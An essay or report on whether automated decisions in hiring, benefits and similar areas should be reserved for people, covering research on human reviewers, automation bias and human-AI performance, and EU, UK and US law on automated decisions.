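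An obvious reply is that the organisation using the machine remains responsible. The sales employer bought the software, decided what to use it for and profits from the time it saves. It can't foresee every decision its human recruiters make either, but we still hold it responsible for them. If an employer can't predict how a system will treat applicants, people can blame it for using the system anyway. The law often holds the organisation responsible too. In the case about humanities grants, the court treated ChatGPT's classifications as the government's own. In Oxford Faculty of Law's *The algorithmic boss*, the employment law scholar Jeremias Adams-Prassl calls the idea that existing law doesn't apply to AI "a very convenient myth".

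This reply settles who should pay compensation, but an organisation can pay even if nobody in it can explain what went wrong. In Arkansas, Fries's group designed the algorithm, the supplier coded it, and state officials used it without noticing either problem. The supplier's president admitted that the cerebral palsy problem was "an error on our part". In emails, officials suggested that people who hadn't appealed had given up their right to contest their cuts, although the officials themselves hadn't known about the error. The algorithm didn't learn anything as it ran, but responsibility was still hard to locate because so many people had a part in the decision.

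Putting a person in charge of each decision may only give the organisation someone to blame. The researcher Madeleine Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash, and Just Tech's *Co-opting or Centering the Human Worker in the Digital Age* explains that workers can similarly absorb the responsibility for a system's failures. If a junior recruiter has to approve 800 rejections in an afternoon, the employer can say that a human made each decision, but it would be unfair to hold the recruiter responsible for them.

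### Is there a general right to a human decision?

Huq's *A Right to a Human Decision* examines four possible grounds for such a right and rejects each as a general justification. The paper is about governments rather than private employers.

One argument that people are owed a human decision is that humans decide more accurately. Huq replies that where both can do the job, machines often make fewer mistakes overall. Machines' mistakes may still fall more heavily on one group than another, but he points out that human decisions can have the same problem.

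Another ground for owing people a human decision is their interest in taking part in decisions about themselves. Huq doubts that facing a human is always more dignified. A hurried official may rank people in minutes, dislike them for bad reasons, and make them discuss their failings in front of a stranger. Someone applying for a benefit that carries a stigma might prefer a program.

Taking part can also correct mistakes. Huq describes Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who was refused housing assistance because an automated background check had wrongly flagged her, until a conscientious official investigated and found the error. Huq accepts that this review helped her, but argues that a right to review would also help people who were correctly refused. People with more money or education may be more likely to appeal, whether or not they have a good case, and reviewers can't always tell who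 is telling the truth.

Suppose an agency wrongly refuses 50 people. Twenty of them appeal, along with 80 people whom it rightly refused, and the reviewer decides 80% of the cases in each group correctly. The reviewer corrects 16 mistakes (20 × 0.8) but makes 16 new ones (80 × 0.2). The total number of mistakes stays at 50, and the 30 wrongly refused people who didn't appeal remain refused.

Whether that makes the appeals pointless depends on how bad each mistake is. If the agency decides who gets home care, leaving a disabled person without help is probably much worse than paying for some care that another person doesn't need, so the 16 corrections are worth having. If it decides which defendants to release before trial, wrongly reversing a decision could lead to a violent crime. Huq is right that reviews harm people too, but this shows only that the case for reviews varies with the decision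 being reviewed.

The third ground is that a government should act for reasons and treat people as individuals. Huq notes that governments often give no reasons. The US Supreme Court, for instance, usually gives no explanation when it refuses to hear a case. He also argues that designers build reasons into a system when they choose its goals and data. On treating people as individuals, he relies partly on Schauer's point that good human judgement also generalises.

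The last ground for a right to a human decision is the effect of machine decisions on society. If decisions cost almost nothing, governments may use their powers more often. Organisations with the most data may gain more power over everyone else, and the law may stop developing if judges no longer have to think about new cases. Huq takes these worries seriously, but doesn't think a right would address them if it depended on scattered individuals choosing to use it. Auditing systems or breaking up concentrations of power would address them more directly.

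Huq still thinks machines shouldn't decide where there isn't enough data, where nobody can measure the outcome of interest, or where the decision has an ethical component. The last limit could cover a great many decisions, since deciding who counts as qualified involves so many value judgements.

Huq tentatively proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" where machines are suitable. Statisticians call a score calibrated when it matches actual outcomes, so that about 70% of people who score 0.7 succeed. Huq would also require sound training data, performance that meets industry standards, and respect for due process, privacy and equality, though he leaves the details for later work. Those details matter because the healthcare algorithm that predicted costs about equally well for Black and White patients would pass the statistical test while directing help away from sicker Black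 patients.

The Arkansas case also suggests that Huq undervalues individual challenges. He would rather organisations tested whole systems than reviewed individual cases, and mentions only in passing that individual reviews might help find wider problems. But in Arkansas, neither the state nor its supplier had found the errors. They came to light because Ethel Jacobs sued over her own care, and finding them helped people who had never appealed.

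### Better machines or more human control?

Other legal scholars support Huq's conclusion. Lobel (2024), in *Automation Rights*, finds it puzzling that lawmakers insist most on a human in the loop when the stakes are high, since there is evidence that automation works well in such fields. In The Regulatory Review, Cary Coglianese predicts that people may one day demand a right to decisions by machines. He says that customers who have used eBay's automated system for disputes between buyers and sellers are more inclined to return than customers who never had a dispute. The result is encouraging, but an unhappy eBay customer can shop elsewhere, and losing a dispute over a purchase is very different from losing home care.

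Shany, in *From digital rights to international human rights* (2023), argues instead that the right to a human decision is becoming a human right. Lawmakers have defended it by arguing that automated decisions are arbitrary, unaccountable and discriminatory, that people can't take part in them, and that machines lack empathy and judge people by their "data shadows". The spread of the right shows that many lawmakers find these claims persuasive. But human officials can also be arbitrary and discriminatory, so some of the claims support a right to a good decision, whether a person or a machine makes it.

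Adams-Prassl's *The Right to a Human Decision* (2026) considers purposes for the right ranging from accuracy to dignity and concludes that the right "has failed on all counts". Adams-Prassl's reason for rejecting it is almost the opposite of Huq's. Huq wants to replace the right with better machines, while Adams-Prassl wants to protect human agency in other ways that would involve people before, after and above the loop.

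In hiring, experienced salespeople could help choose what the model should predict before the employer trains it, and rejected applicants could take new evidence to somebody with the power to change the result. Somebody else could look at all the rejections together and withdraw the system if they showed a pattern nobody was willing to defend. None of these people would have to decide every application. Together they could give applicants most of what they are owed under the arguments from individual consideration, reasons and responsibility, but only if the employer gave them enough time and authority.

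### What people think is fair

People often consider a decision less fair if they think a machine made it. David Newman, Nathanael Fast and Derek Harmon tested this in *When Eliminating Bias Isn't Fair* (2020), using four laboratory experiments with 798 participants and a randomised experiment with 1,654 people in an organisation. They compared reactions to identical personnel decisions attributed to either an algorithm or a human. People thought the algorithm's procedure was less fair because they assumed it ignored context and qualities that are hard to measure, and so relied on less accurate information.

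Surveys of the public show similar doubts. In December 2022, the Pew Research Center asked 11,004 American adults about AI in hiring, and 71% opposed letting it make the final decision, while 7% were in favour. Opinion on using it to review applications was more divided, with 41% against and 28% in favour. Yet 47% thought AI would be better than people at treating all applicants the same way, and only 15% thought it would be worse. The survey took place within weeks of ChatGPT's release, so opinions may have changed. But in a survey that the research firm Gartner published in 2025, only 26% of job candidates trusted AI to evaluate them fairly.

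People's choices can differ from their survey answers. Most applicants who were given a choice in Jabarian and Henkel's experiment picked the AI interviewer, although human recruiters still made the hiring decisions.

Such reactions are evidence about legitimacy for two reasons. The people judged may have noticed a real fault, such as a form with no room for the fact that matters most in their case. Institutions also depend on people's cooperation. The psychologist Tom Tyler and others have found that people are more willing to comply with the law when they feel officials have heard them, though Huq notes that other researchers have questioned this finding.

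But people can be wrong about whether a procedure is fair. In Newman and colleagues' experiments the decisions were identical, so the difference in ratings came from what people assumed about the decision-maker. If an algorithm had considered everything a manager would have, the participants' main objection would have been mistaken. People can also be satisfied with an unjust procedure. An applicant who enjoys a conversation with an AI interviewer can't tell from it whether the system marks down people with her accent.

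An employer whose applicants distrust its software should therefore find out what they think it misses. If they say it ignores years spent caring for a relative, the employer can check whether it does, and whether those years help predict how well someone will do the job. The employer may then have to change the system, or may be able to show applicants that they were mistaken. If applicants would still object to a system that included everything they wanted counted, their objection is closer to Tasioulas's, and improving the software won't answer it.

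## Does a human reviewer keep the decision in human hands?

Organisations usually respond to objections like these by having the machine recommend and a person approve. *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (University of Washington, 2025) cites a survey in which 80% of organisations using AI hiring tools said they don't reject applicants without human review. The reviewer is supposed to catch the machine's mistakes and take responsibility for the result, while the employer still saves most of the time that full automation would save.

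### Reviewing 800 rejections

In the invented sales example, the model rejects 800 applicants, 50 of whom are qualified. Suppose a recruiter reads all 800 applications and reverses the rejections that look wrong to her. If she reverses 20% of the wrong rejections and 4% of the correct ones, she reinstates 10 qualified people (50 × 0.2) and 30 unqualified ones (750 × 0.04).

| Among the 800 | Model alone | After review |
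|---|---|---|
| Qualified people rejected | 50 | 40 |
| Unqualified people accepted | 0 | 30 |
| Total mistakes | 50 | 70 |

The recruiter does better than chance, since one in four of the people she lets in is qualified, compared with one in sixteen of all the rejected applicants. She still adds more mistakes than she corrects, because the rejected group has 15 unqualified people for every qualified one. To reduce the total number of mistakes, she would have to be more than 15 times as likely to reverse a wrong rejection as a correct one, and she is only five times as likely.

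Her review may still be worth having if turning away a qualified person is more than three times as bad as accepting an unqualified one. But if the employer has only 200 places, the 40 people she lets in must replace 40 of the model's choices. If she picks which of the model's choices to replace at random, about 30 of the people she removes will be qualified, compared with 10 of the people she lets in. The employer will then end up with about 130 qualified hires instead of 150.

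To do better, the recruiter needs facts that the model didn't have, such as a mistake in an applicant's record. If she reads the same CV as the model, she has little to add. She also needs to know that only one rejection in sixteen is wrong, so that she doesn't reverse rejections on a hunch. Later, she needs to find out how the applicants she reinstated performed.

Knowing where the mistakes were likely to be would help the recruiter most. Suppose 100 of the 800 applicants scored just below the threshold, including 30 of the 50 qualified people. If she reads only those 100 applications and judges them exactly as well as before, she lets in 6 qualified people and about 3 unqualified ones. She now reduces the number of mistakes while reading an eighth as many applications.

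### Automation bias and bad overrides

A reviewer may also judge less independently than this recruiter does. Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it adequately. Green (2021) describes two forms of it in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*. A recruiter makes an omission error if she misses a problem because the software didn't flag it, and a commission error if she follows a recommendation that the CV in front of her contradicts.

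Experts make both errors, and they keep making them even after being trained and explicitly told to check. This is partly because rare failures are hard to watch for, as Bainbridge pointed out, but people also overrate machines that fail often. When police in London checked matches from a live facial recognition system, they judged the matches correct three times as often as they actually were.

Telling reviewers to disagree more often doesn't solve the problem. Some official guidance treats a decision as automated if the reviewer agrees with the machine too often, but a recruiter could comply by reversing 40 of the 800 rejections at random, which would let through two or three qualified people. People who overrule machines often do it badly, as the managers who overruled the job test did. Green cites evidence that American judges frequently overrule risk scores to detain defendants whom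 the tool would release, and that they are often harsher on Black defendants than on White defendants with the same score.

Green examined 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies on human oversight of government algorithms. The stricter ones call for "meaningful" oversight, which generally requires that reviewers can overrule the algorithm, understand it, and weigh all the relevant information themselves. Many officials can already overrule the algorithm. Explanations can make people trust a recommendation more even when it is wrong. In experiments, people who saw a risk score gave more weight to risk, apparently without noticing.

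### How approval can protect a bad system

Green's more serious objection is that a reviewer who can't correct a flawed system may still make it look safe enough to use. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider scores from COMPAS, the tool that predicts reoffending, as long as they kept their discretion and saw a list of warnings about the tool. The court upheld the sentence in that case partly because the trial judge would have imposed it without the score. Green replies that there is no reason to show judges a score that can't change any sentence. If a score can change a sentence, Green argues, the court's doubts about its accuracy still matter, and a judge's discretion doesn't make it more accurate.

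Officials can also describe the same tool in whichever way suits them. Austria's public employment service praised its job-seeker algorithm as objective and precise, but when critics raised concerns, it called the tool a mere "second opinion" that staff would review. Leaders can then take credit for the algorithm's successes and blame its failures on the staff who approved its output.

Clyde (2021) goes too far in *Human-in-the-Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability* by adding that an organisation with enough staff to review every decision properly would have no need to automate. Checking an application can take less time than judging it from scratch, and an employer can choose which ones to check. But an employer that counts all the time saved by automation and also claims that people reconsider every case is probably wrong about one of them.

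If a system is too unreliable to use without a reviewer, Green's evidence gives little reason to trust it when a reviewer is added. The organisation should improve the system or stop using it. The evidence doesn't show that organisations should remove reviewers and change nothing else, and Green doesn't recommend that.

### Are people and machines better together?

A large collection of experiments supports some of this pessimism. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people and the AI did alone and together. To compare different tasks, the researchers used Hedges' g, roughly the difference between two averages divided by the spread of individual results. A g of 0.2 is usually considered small and 0.5 medium.

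People working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23). For the second comparison, g was −0.27 on tasks where people chose between fixed options, as they do when deciding who is eligible. It was 0.19 on tasks such as writing or making images, though that result could be due to chance.

The outcome depended heavily on whether people or the AI did better alone. Where people did better, combining the two beat either alone (g = 0.46), but where the AI did better, adding people made the result worse than the AI's alone (g = −0.54). In one experiment that used the same set-up for several tasks, people spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. In identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%.

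In over 95% of the systems studied, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesise that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust themselves, which fits the two examples. Telling people how confident the AI was, or giving them an explanation, made no significant difference on average.

An employer usually buys a model because it expects the model to predict better than its recruiters. If the employer is right, it should expect decisions to be less accurate when a recruiter has the final say than when the model decides alone. If a recruiter must decide, for legal reasons or because someone has to be accountable, showing her the model's output will probably make her decisions more accurate.

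Results varied widely around this average, and most of the systems tested were older than today's language models. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI, using 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35), although only 171 results allowed the second comparison. This time explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone, which is a reason not to dismiss them yet. AI agents found and read the papers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so some of the data may be wrong. Still, the same pattern has now appeared in two almost entirely separate sets of studies.

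### Biased recommendations and arbitrary scores

Reviewers might be worth having even if they reduced average accuracy, provided they stopped the machine from discriminating. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) tested whether they would, using data from 528 people recruited online in the United States. Each participant had four minutes to read five CVs for a job and choose three people to interview. Four candidates were equally qualified men, two White and two Black, Asian or Hispanic, and the fifth was plainly unsuitable. Participants first chose without help. In three further rounds they saw neutral, moderately biased or severely biased recommendations that they believed came from an AI. The researchers based the moderate bias on how real models had ranked CVs.

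Without AI recommendations, participants choosing people for well-paid jobs had a 49% chance of picking mostly White candidates. This rose to 75% when the AI moderately favoured White candidates and 90% when it severely favoured them. It fell to 25% when the AI moderately favoured the other candidates and 9% when it severely favoured them. Some participants who called the recommendations poor or unimportant still followed them.

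The university's summary reports that bias dropped 13% when participants first took an implicit association test, which measures unconscious associations, and suggests that employers might use such tests in training. The paper describes the 13% drop only as a trend, and none of the direct comparisons behind it was statistically significant.

The participants weren't professional recruiters. The four main candidates were also equally good, so the AI's recommendation was a natural tie-breaker, and following it never meant choosing a worse candidate. The bias was hard to notice too, because each participant saw only one round at each level, and two recommended White candidates on one screen could be a coincidence. But a recruiter who reviews cases one at a time has a similar problem, because a pattern that is obvious across 800 decisions may be invisible in any single one. Brookings' *AI's threat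 to individual autonomy in hiring decisions* concludes that rules calling for a human in the loop don't deal with this problem.

Experienced staff with fuller information may be harder to sway. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment on 19,545 real applications to a selective American university in 2022. The researchers trained two models on past admissions decisions from slightly different years. The models were about equally accurate, but they gave different scores out of ten to 73.2% of applicants. For each applicant, the researchers randomly chose which model's score the admissions officers saw. This let them measure the effect of a higher score without deliberately giving anyone a bad one.

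Where the models disagreed, showing officers the higher score raised an applicant's probability of admission by an estimated 0.42 percentage points, which could easily be due to chance. Lee and colleagues conclude that the officers' decisions hardly depended on which score they saw. But the experiment can't rule out a modest effect. The standard error was 0.33 points, so the true effect could be as large as about one point. Because the university admitted only 5.44% of applicants, an extra point would raise an average applicant's chances by nearly a fifth.

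The officers read essays and recommendation letters and treated the score as a rough guide, with no cut-off. The participants in Wilson and colleagues' study had less time, less information and a direct recommendation. The two studies differ in too many ways to show which of these differences mattered most, but they show that "human review" can mean very different amounts of human influence.

Resisting an arbitrary score also doesn't show that an officer judges well. An officer who never looked at the scores would have passed this test, even if the scores contained something useful. Lee and colleagues deliberately did not ask whether the decisions were correct, because a college admits a class for several competing reasons and has no agreed right answer to compare the decisions with.

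### When people know something the model doesn't

The best evidence for human discretion comes from people who can gather information themselves. Lee and colleagues describe research on staff who screen calls about possible child neglect in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. These workers were less likely to follow a risk score when the score they saw was wrong. In another study of the same office, they reduced the gap between Black and White children's rates of referral for investigation from 20% under the algorithm alone to 9%. Discretion had the opposite effect in Kentucky, where judges who departed from a recommended bail decision treated Black defendants more harshly than similar White ones.

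*Discretion in the Loop* (Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues, 2025) studied college advisers at Georgia State University. In a trial that began with students entering in 2016, 520 students had specially trained advisers who used an algorithm's warnings about who was struggling, and 517 had ordinary advisers. After four years the first group had higher grades and more credits, and after six years their graduation rate was 7% higher.

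The five advisers held 5,269 meetings and logged what they did in each. In a case similar to one they logged, a student tells an adviser that a medical condition makes it hard to walk far, and the adviser plans a timetable with classrooms close together. An algorithm that uses only grades and enrolment data can't detect this need.

To check whether advisers had information that an algorithm lacked, the researchers compared students who were similar according to the algorithm. If an adviser's choice of action was still related to how those students later did, the adviser might have had such information. Five kinds of action showed this relationship, and the researchers estimate from this that two in three of the advisers' interventions were "plausibly" targeted using information the algorithm lacked. The advisers' notes support this, because they mention money problems, career plans and personal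 circumstances.

Schechtman and colleagues prove that records like these can't establish expertise by themselves, since an action and a student's later grades could be related for other reasons. The trial also compared two whole advising programmes, so it doesn't show how much of the benefit came from discretion. Of the eleven institutions that tried the programme, only Georgia State saw significant gains.

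Even so, the advisers were in a much better position than the recruiter with 800 CVs. They met students repeatedly, could ask questions, and were deciding what help to give rather than who qualified. An employer that wants the same benefit would have to let its reviewers contact applicants, which takes far longer than approving a list.

### Giving people more than a signature

An employer could divide the work so that the machine may accept people but never reject them. Nowak (2026), in *AllotNet*, proposes a strict version of this division for humanitarian aid, where budgets are falling and a wrong refusal can leave a family without food. The machine ranks households in a queue, and a person makes the decisions. People set how much each criterion counts, and they can find out why a household ranks where it does because the model's weights are readable.

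Nobody has tried this with real households. Nowak tested the model on an invented population whose preferences he had written down in advance, and it recovered them well. That is a sensible check on the software, but it doesn't show whether people working through the queue would make good decisions.

A queue can also reject people without anyone saying so. If the sales employer's recruiters have time to review only 200 of the 800 applications in the queue, the other 600 applicants miss out because of where the machine placed them. The recruiters will also know that the machine accepted none of the people in the queue, which may bias them against those applicants. The design works better where there is no fixed number of places, as when an agency renews benefits, and where staff have time to review the whole queue.

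A machine could instead abstain when it has too little evidence. *When AI Should Not Decide* (Alsayed, 2026) tested this on job interview answers. A language model looked for evidence on three criteria for each skill. The system rejected an applicant only if the answer showed bad practice on at least one criterion, advanced them only if it showed good practice on all three, and otherwise deferred the decision. An applicant who never mentions angry customers hasn't shown that she handles them badly, so the system shouldn't count the omission against her.

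The fullest version also checked that the model's quotations appeared in the answer, and deferred if rewording the answer changed the decision. Alsayed compared this version with simpler methods on 216 answers. The counts below are calculated from his percentages.

| Method | Answers decided | Decisions that disagreed with the reference |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical scores only | 154 | 3 |
| Evidence for each criterion | 200 | 9 |
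| Evidence, checked quotations and rewording test | 184 | 7 |

Deciding fewer cases generally meant fewer disagreements, but it was an inefficient way to avoid them. The rewording test deferred 11 extra answers, and the system had already agreed with the reference on ten of them. A language model wrote all the answers, and AI helped produce the reference decisions, so the experiment is weak evidence about real applicants. It also didn't test what happens after a deferral. A person who receives a deferred answer can do better than the machine only by learning more. A recruiter has a good chance of learning more if they can ask the applicant about angry customers, but not if they only reread the same thin answer.

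In a third design, the recruiter records her own judgement before she sees the model's score, so the score can't influence that first judgement. The employer can average her score with the model's, which reduces noise as adding a second interviewer would. It can also check later which of them was right when they disagreed. But the recruiter still has to read every application, so this design saves no reading time, and the employer needs a rule for settling disagreements. If she can change her mind freely after seeing the score, automation bias may return. None of the hiring, admissions or advising studies described here tested this design. Wilson and colleagues' participants first chose without help, but they then saw recommendations about other sets of candidates, so they never had to reconcile a recommendation with their own earlier choice.

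People could also set and audit the rule while the machine applies it. Green proposes something like this for governments. Before using an algorithm for important decisions, an agency would have to justify it in writing, show evidence that any human review improves the results, and get public approval. A private employer has no equivalent public whose approval it could seek, but it could demand the same evidence from its supplier and its own managers.

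The employer could audit the sales model by choosing 100 of the 800 rejected applicants at random and having them interviewed by people who don't know their scores. About six should turn out to be qualified. That is too few for a precise error rate, but if four of them had gaps in their work history, the employer would know to check how the model treats gaps. Changing that rule would help more people than reversing one rejection, because it would apply to everyone with a similar gap, including future applicants. Qualified people outside the sample would remain rejected in the meantime, so they would still need a way to challenge the result.

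The evidence for dividing work in this way is thin. Only three of the 106 experiments in the 2024 meta-analysis gave people and machines separate parts of a task in advance. Together they slightly outperformed the better of the two working alone (g = 0.22), but the margin of error runs from −0.42 to 0.87. In the 2026 update, dividing the work was associated with better results, though Vaccaro and colleagues warn that other features of those experiments might explain the improvement. Splitting a task into parts also differs from having people write a rule and audit it.

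An employer that keeps a reviewer can at least test whether she is deciding anything. It could randomly show her one of two equally accurate scores, as in the admissions experiment, and check whether her decisions follow the score she sees. It could also mix in some applications that it knows the model misjudged, and count how many of the model's errors she corrects and how many of its correct decisions she reverses.

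## Which decisions does the law reserve for people?

The test in most laws on automated decisions is whether a person took part in a decision, not whether that person improved it. *The right to human decision*, a 2026 paper from the machine learning conference ICML, reports that the African Union, Canada, China, the European Union, the United Arab Emirates, the United States and Uruguay have all endorsed some right to a human decision. The paper distinguishes three forms of this right. People may be able to contest a machine's decision before a human reviewer, choose to have a human decide instead of a machine, or rely on a law that excludes machines from a whole class of decisions.

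A right to contest, a right to opt out and an exclusion would work very differently for the 800 people whom the invented sales employer's model rejects. If applicants can contest a rejection, the employer reconsiders only those who complain, and they may not be the 50 who are qualified. If applicants can opt out, they must choose between the model and a recruiter before they know which would treat them better. An exclusion would require the employer to have a person decide all 800 cases, even for applicants who would prefer the model.

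From January 2027, California's privacy regulations let people opt out of automated decisions, including those about hiring. But a business need not offer the opt-out if people can appeal to a human reviewer who can overturn the decision. German administrative law is one of the few laws that reserve decisions for people because they require judgement. Since 2017, a German agency may fully automate an official decision only if legislation permits it and the decision leaves no room for discretion or evaluative judgement.

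### When a score is the decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The preamble lists online recruitment without human intervention as an example, so the right covers rejected applicants as well as dismissed employees.

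An organisation may still automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the result. European data protection authorities read "necessary" narrowly, but they accept in their 2018 guidelines that an employer with tens of thousands of applications may need full automation to sift out irrelevant ones. The sales employer, with only 1,000 applications, would have a weaker case for full automation.

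In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The case involved SCHUFA, a German agency that sells scores estimating how likely people are to repay their debts. After a bank refused someone a loan, SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a score and that the bank had made the decision. Accepting that argument would have left a way around Article 22. The agency would have owed no explanation because it had made no decision, and the bank couldn't have given one because it didn't know how the agency had calculated the score.

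Suppliers of hiring software use the same defence, as Workday does in the American case about its screening tools. After the SCHUFA judgment, a European supplier could itself be making the decision if its "fit" score largely determines whom recruiters reject. But the judgment concerned credit, and "strongly" is vague, so courts will have to work out how much weight a recruiter may give a score before the score counts as the decision.

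In February 2025 the court ruled on what companies must explain about automated decisions. An Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The court held that people in this position can ask for an intelligible account of the procedure and principles applied to their data. A complicated formula is not enough, but explaining how different data would have changed the result may be. A company that wants to protect a trade secret must show the disputed information to the authority or court, which then weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's interest in an explanation.

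With the small hiring model, the employer could tell an applicant who scored 0.38 with one year's experience that three years would have raised her score to 0.62, above the threshold. But she wouldn't learn from this explanation why a year is worth 0.5, or whether experience should count at all.

### Loosening Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 in a package called the Digital Omnibus. The proposal would let an organisation treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. The sales employer would then no longer have to argue that it had too many applications to read. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that Article 22 would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions.

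National governments, which negotiate in the Council of the EU, seem to have been unwilling to accept this. The Council's presidency circulated a *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026) on 20 February, and EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) found that the changes to Article 22 appeared to have been removed. This was only a negotiating draft, and the current Article 22 applies unless the Council and the European Parliament both adopt an amendment.

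Britain has loosened its rules further than the Commission proposed. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the UK's version of Article 22 with rules that took effect in February 2026. An organisation no longer needs one of the three special grounds for most solely automated decisions. It must tell people about the decision and let them give their views, get a person to intervene and contest the result. Tighter limits remain for decisions based on sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnicity.

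A British employer can therefore let a model reject 800 applicants, provided it has an ordinary lawful basis for using their data and offers these safeguards. In effect, Parliament replaced a ban with exceptions on solely automated decisions with a right to contest them. The Act also treats a decision as solely automated if there was no "meaningful human involvement", so an employer can't avoid the safeguards merely by having somebody click "approve".

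### High-risk systems and platform work

The EU's AI Act of 2024 mostly regulates how organisations use machines in decisions, without saying which decisions people must make. Its list of high-risk uses includes filtering job applications, evaluating candidates, and deciding on promotion and dismissal. It also includes public authorities' assessments of who is eligible for essential benefits. Suppliers must design these systems so that people can oversee them and override their output. Organisations that use them must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

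The Act also gives people a right to an explanation when a decision based on a high-risk system's output seriously affects them. Unlike Article 22, this right covers decisions in which a person had the final say. The Act also bans a few uses, such as inferring employees' emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons.

The duties for high-risk systems in employment and benefits were due to start in August 2026, but an amending regulation that came into force in July postponed them to 2 December 2027. Until then, an employer's duties under Article 22 and discrimination law matter more in practice than the Act's rules on oversight.

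The EU's 2024 Platform Work Directive has a much firmer rule for people who get work through apps. A human must make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account, and any other decision that is equally harmful. According to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive*, workers can also get a human review of significant decisions and contest decisions about their working conditions. *EU* (2026), a news release by the campaign group Human Rights Watch, adds that platforms must consult workers' representatives before introducing or substantially changing automated systems.

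Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met the deadline, according to a report by the news site EUobserver, relayed in Europinione's *Quattro paesi ue hanno implementato legge per proteggere lavoratori piattaforma* (2026). 444's *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (2026) reports that Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had partly complied. Human Rights Watch found that eight countries, including Germany, hadn't even published a draft law by late November.

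The delay matters because workers generally can't enforce a directive against a private company until national law implements it. If an algorithm closes a German courier's account, the courier can still use Article 22, with its exceptions, but probably not the directive's stricter rule. Silvia Rainone of the European Trade Union Institute told EUobserver that the missed deadline was neither surprising nor dramatic, especially in countries with recent or upcoming elections. She was more worried that some governments, including Czechia's, would use the new laws to weaken existing protections.

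### California's two bills

California's Senate Bill 947, which the governor signed on 30 September 2026, sets a similar limit from 1 July 2027. The statute, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), forbids employers to rely solely on an automated decision system when they discipline or dismiss an employee. An employer that relies "primarily" on the system's output must have a human corroborate the decision. The employer may not use the output if the human can't corroborate it or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading.

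An employer that relied primarily on a system must tell the employee so in writing, state that a human corroborated the output, and name someone to contact. The employee can ask for a description of the data about them that the system used.

The human may corroborate the decision with the same data that produced it. Suppose software at the sales employer flags a salesperson for inventing orders because her login created twelve orders that no customer confirmed. A manager can open the log, see the twelve orders and corroborate the result. If a colleague used her login, the manager would have to look beyond the log to find out. The statute lists witness interviews, personnel files and work product as evidence the manager may use, but doesn't require any of them. The bill's sponsor had promised "independent verification" in *McNerney Introduces No Robo Bosses Act of 2026 to Ensure Human Oversight*,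 a press release from his office.

That sponsor, Senator Jerry McNerney, had got a broader bill through the California Legislature a year earlier. *Senate Bill No. 7* (2025) would have required the human reviewer to compile and review any other relevant information, not just the data behind the output. It covered independent contractors, including those who lose access to work because a platform deactivates their account. Employers would have had to give workers 30 days' notice of a new system and describe any quotas it set or measured.

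The 2025 bill would also have required employers to tell job applicants that they were using an automated system, and an automatic email would have been enough. Its human review requirement covered only discipline, termination and deactivation, so a model could still have rejected all 800 sales applicants without anyone reading their applications.

It would also have stopped employers from using customer ratings as a system's only or main input for employment decisions. This restriction is unusual because it limits what a rule can contain instead of how an employer applies the rule to one person. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in October 2025, writing that if employers used reviews unfairly, legislation should "address those specific scenarios rather than ban this practice altogether". BenefitsPRO (2025), which quotes his message, reports that he also found the bill too broad and worried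 that its notice requirements would burden businesses that use fairly harmless tools.

Legislators narrowed the second bill before it reached the governor. The successive versions in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) show that they changed "worker" to "employee", dropped deactivation, and removed a provision that would have let workers sue for damages themselves. The state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors can enforce the law, and the penalty is $500 per violation. The law does not protect drivers who work for an app as independent contractors, although dismissal by algorithm is most familiar on platforms.

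Colorado's Senate Bill 205, passed in 2024, covered hiring and dismissal, along with lending, housing, healthcare and essential government services. Where an AI system was a "substantial factor" in a decision against someone, the organisation had to give its main reasons, let the person correct wrong data and offer an appeal, with human review if technically feasible. In August 2025 legislators postponed the law from February to June 2026 so they could revise it. The 2024 text is therefore better evidence of what they first chose to require than of what Colorado employers must do now.

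### Are applicants protected less than employees?

| Law | Rejected applicant | Dismissed worker | When the protection applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Human decision, with exceptions | Human decision, with exceptions | Decision is solely automated |
| UK Act of 2025 | Human intervention on request | Human intervention on request | No meaningful human involvement |
| AI Act, from December 2027 | Human oversight of the system | Human oversight of the system | Use is high-risk |
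| Platform Work Directive | Mainly information about the system | A human must decide | Work comes through a platform |
| California, SB 947 | None | A human must corroborate | Employer relies primarily on the system |
| Colorado, 2024 text | Appeal, with human review if feasible | Appeal, with human review if feasible | AI is a substantial factor |

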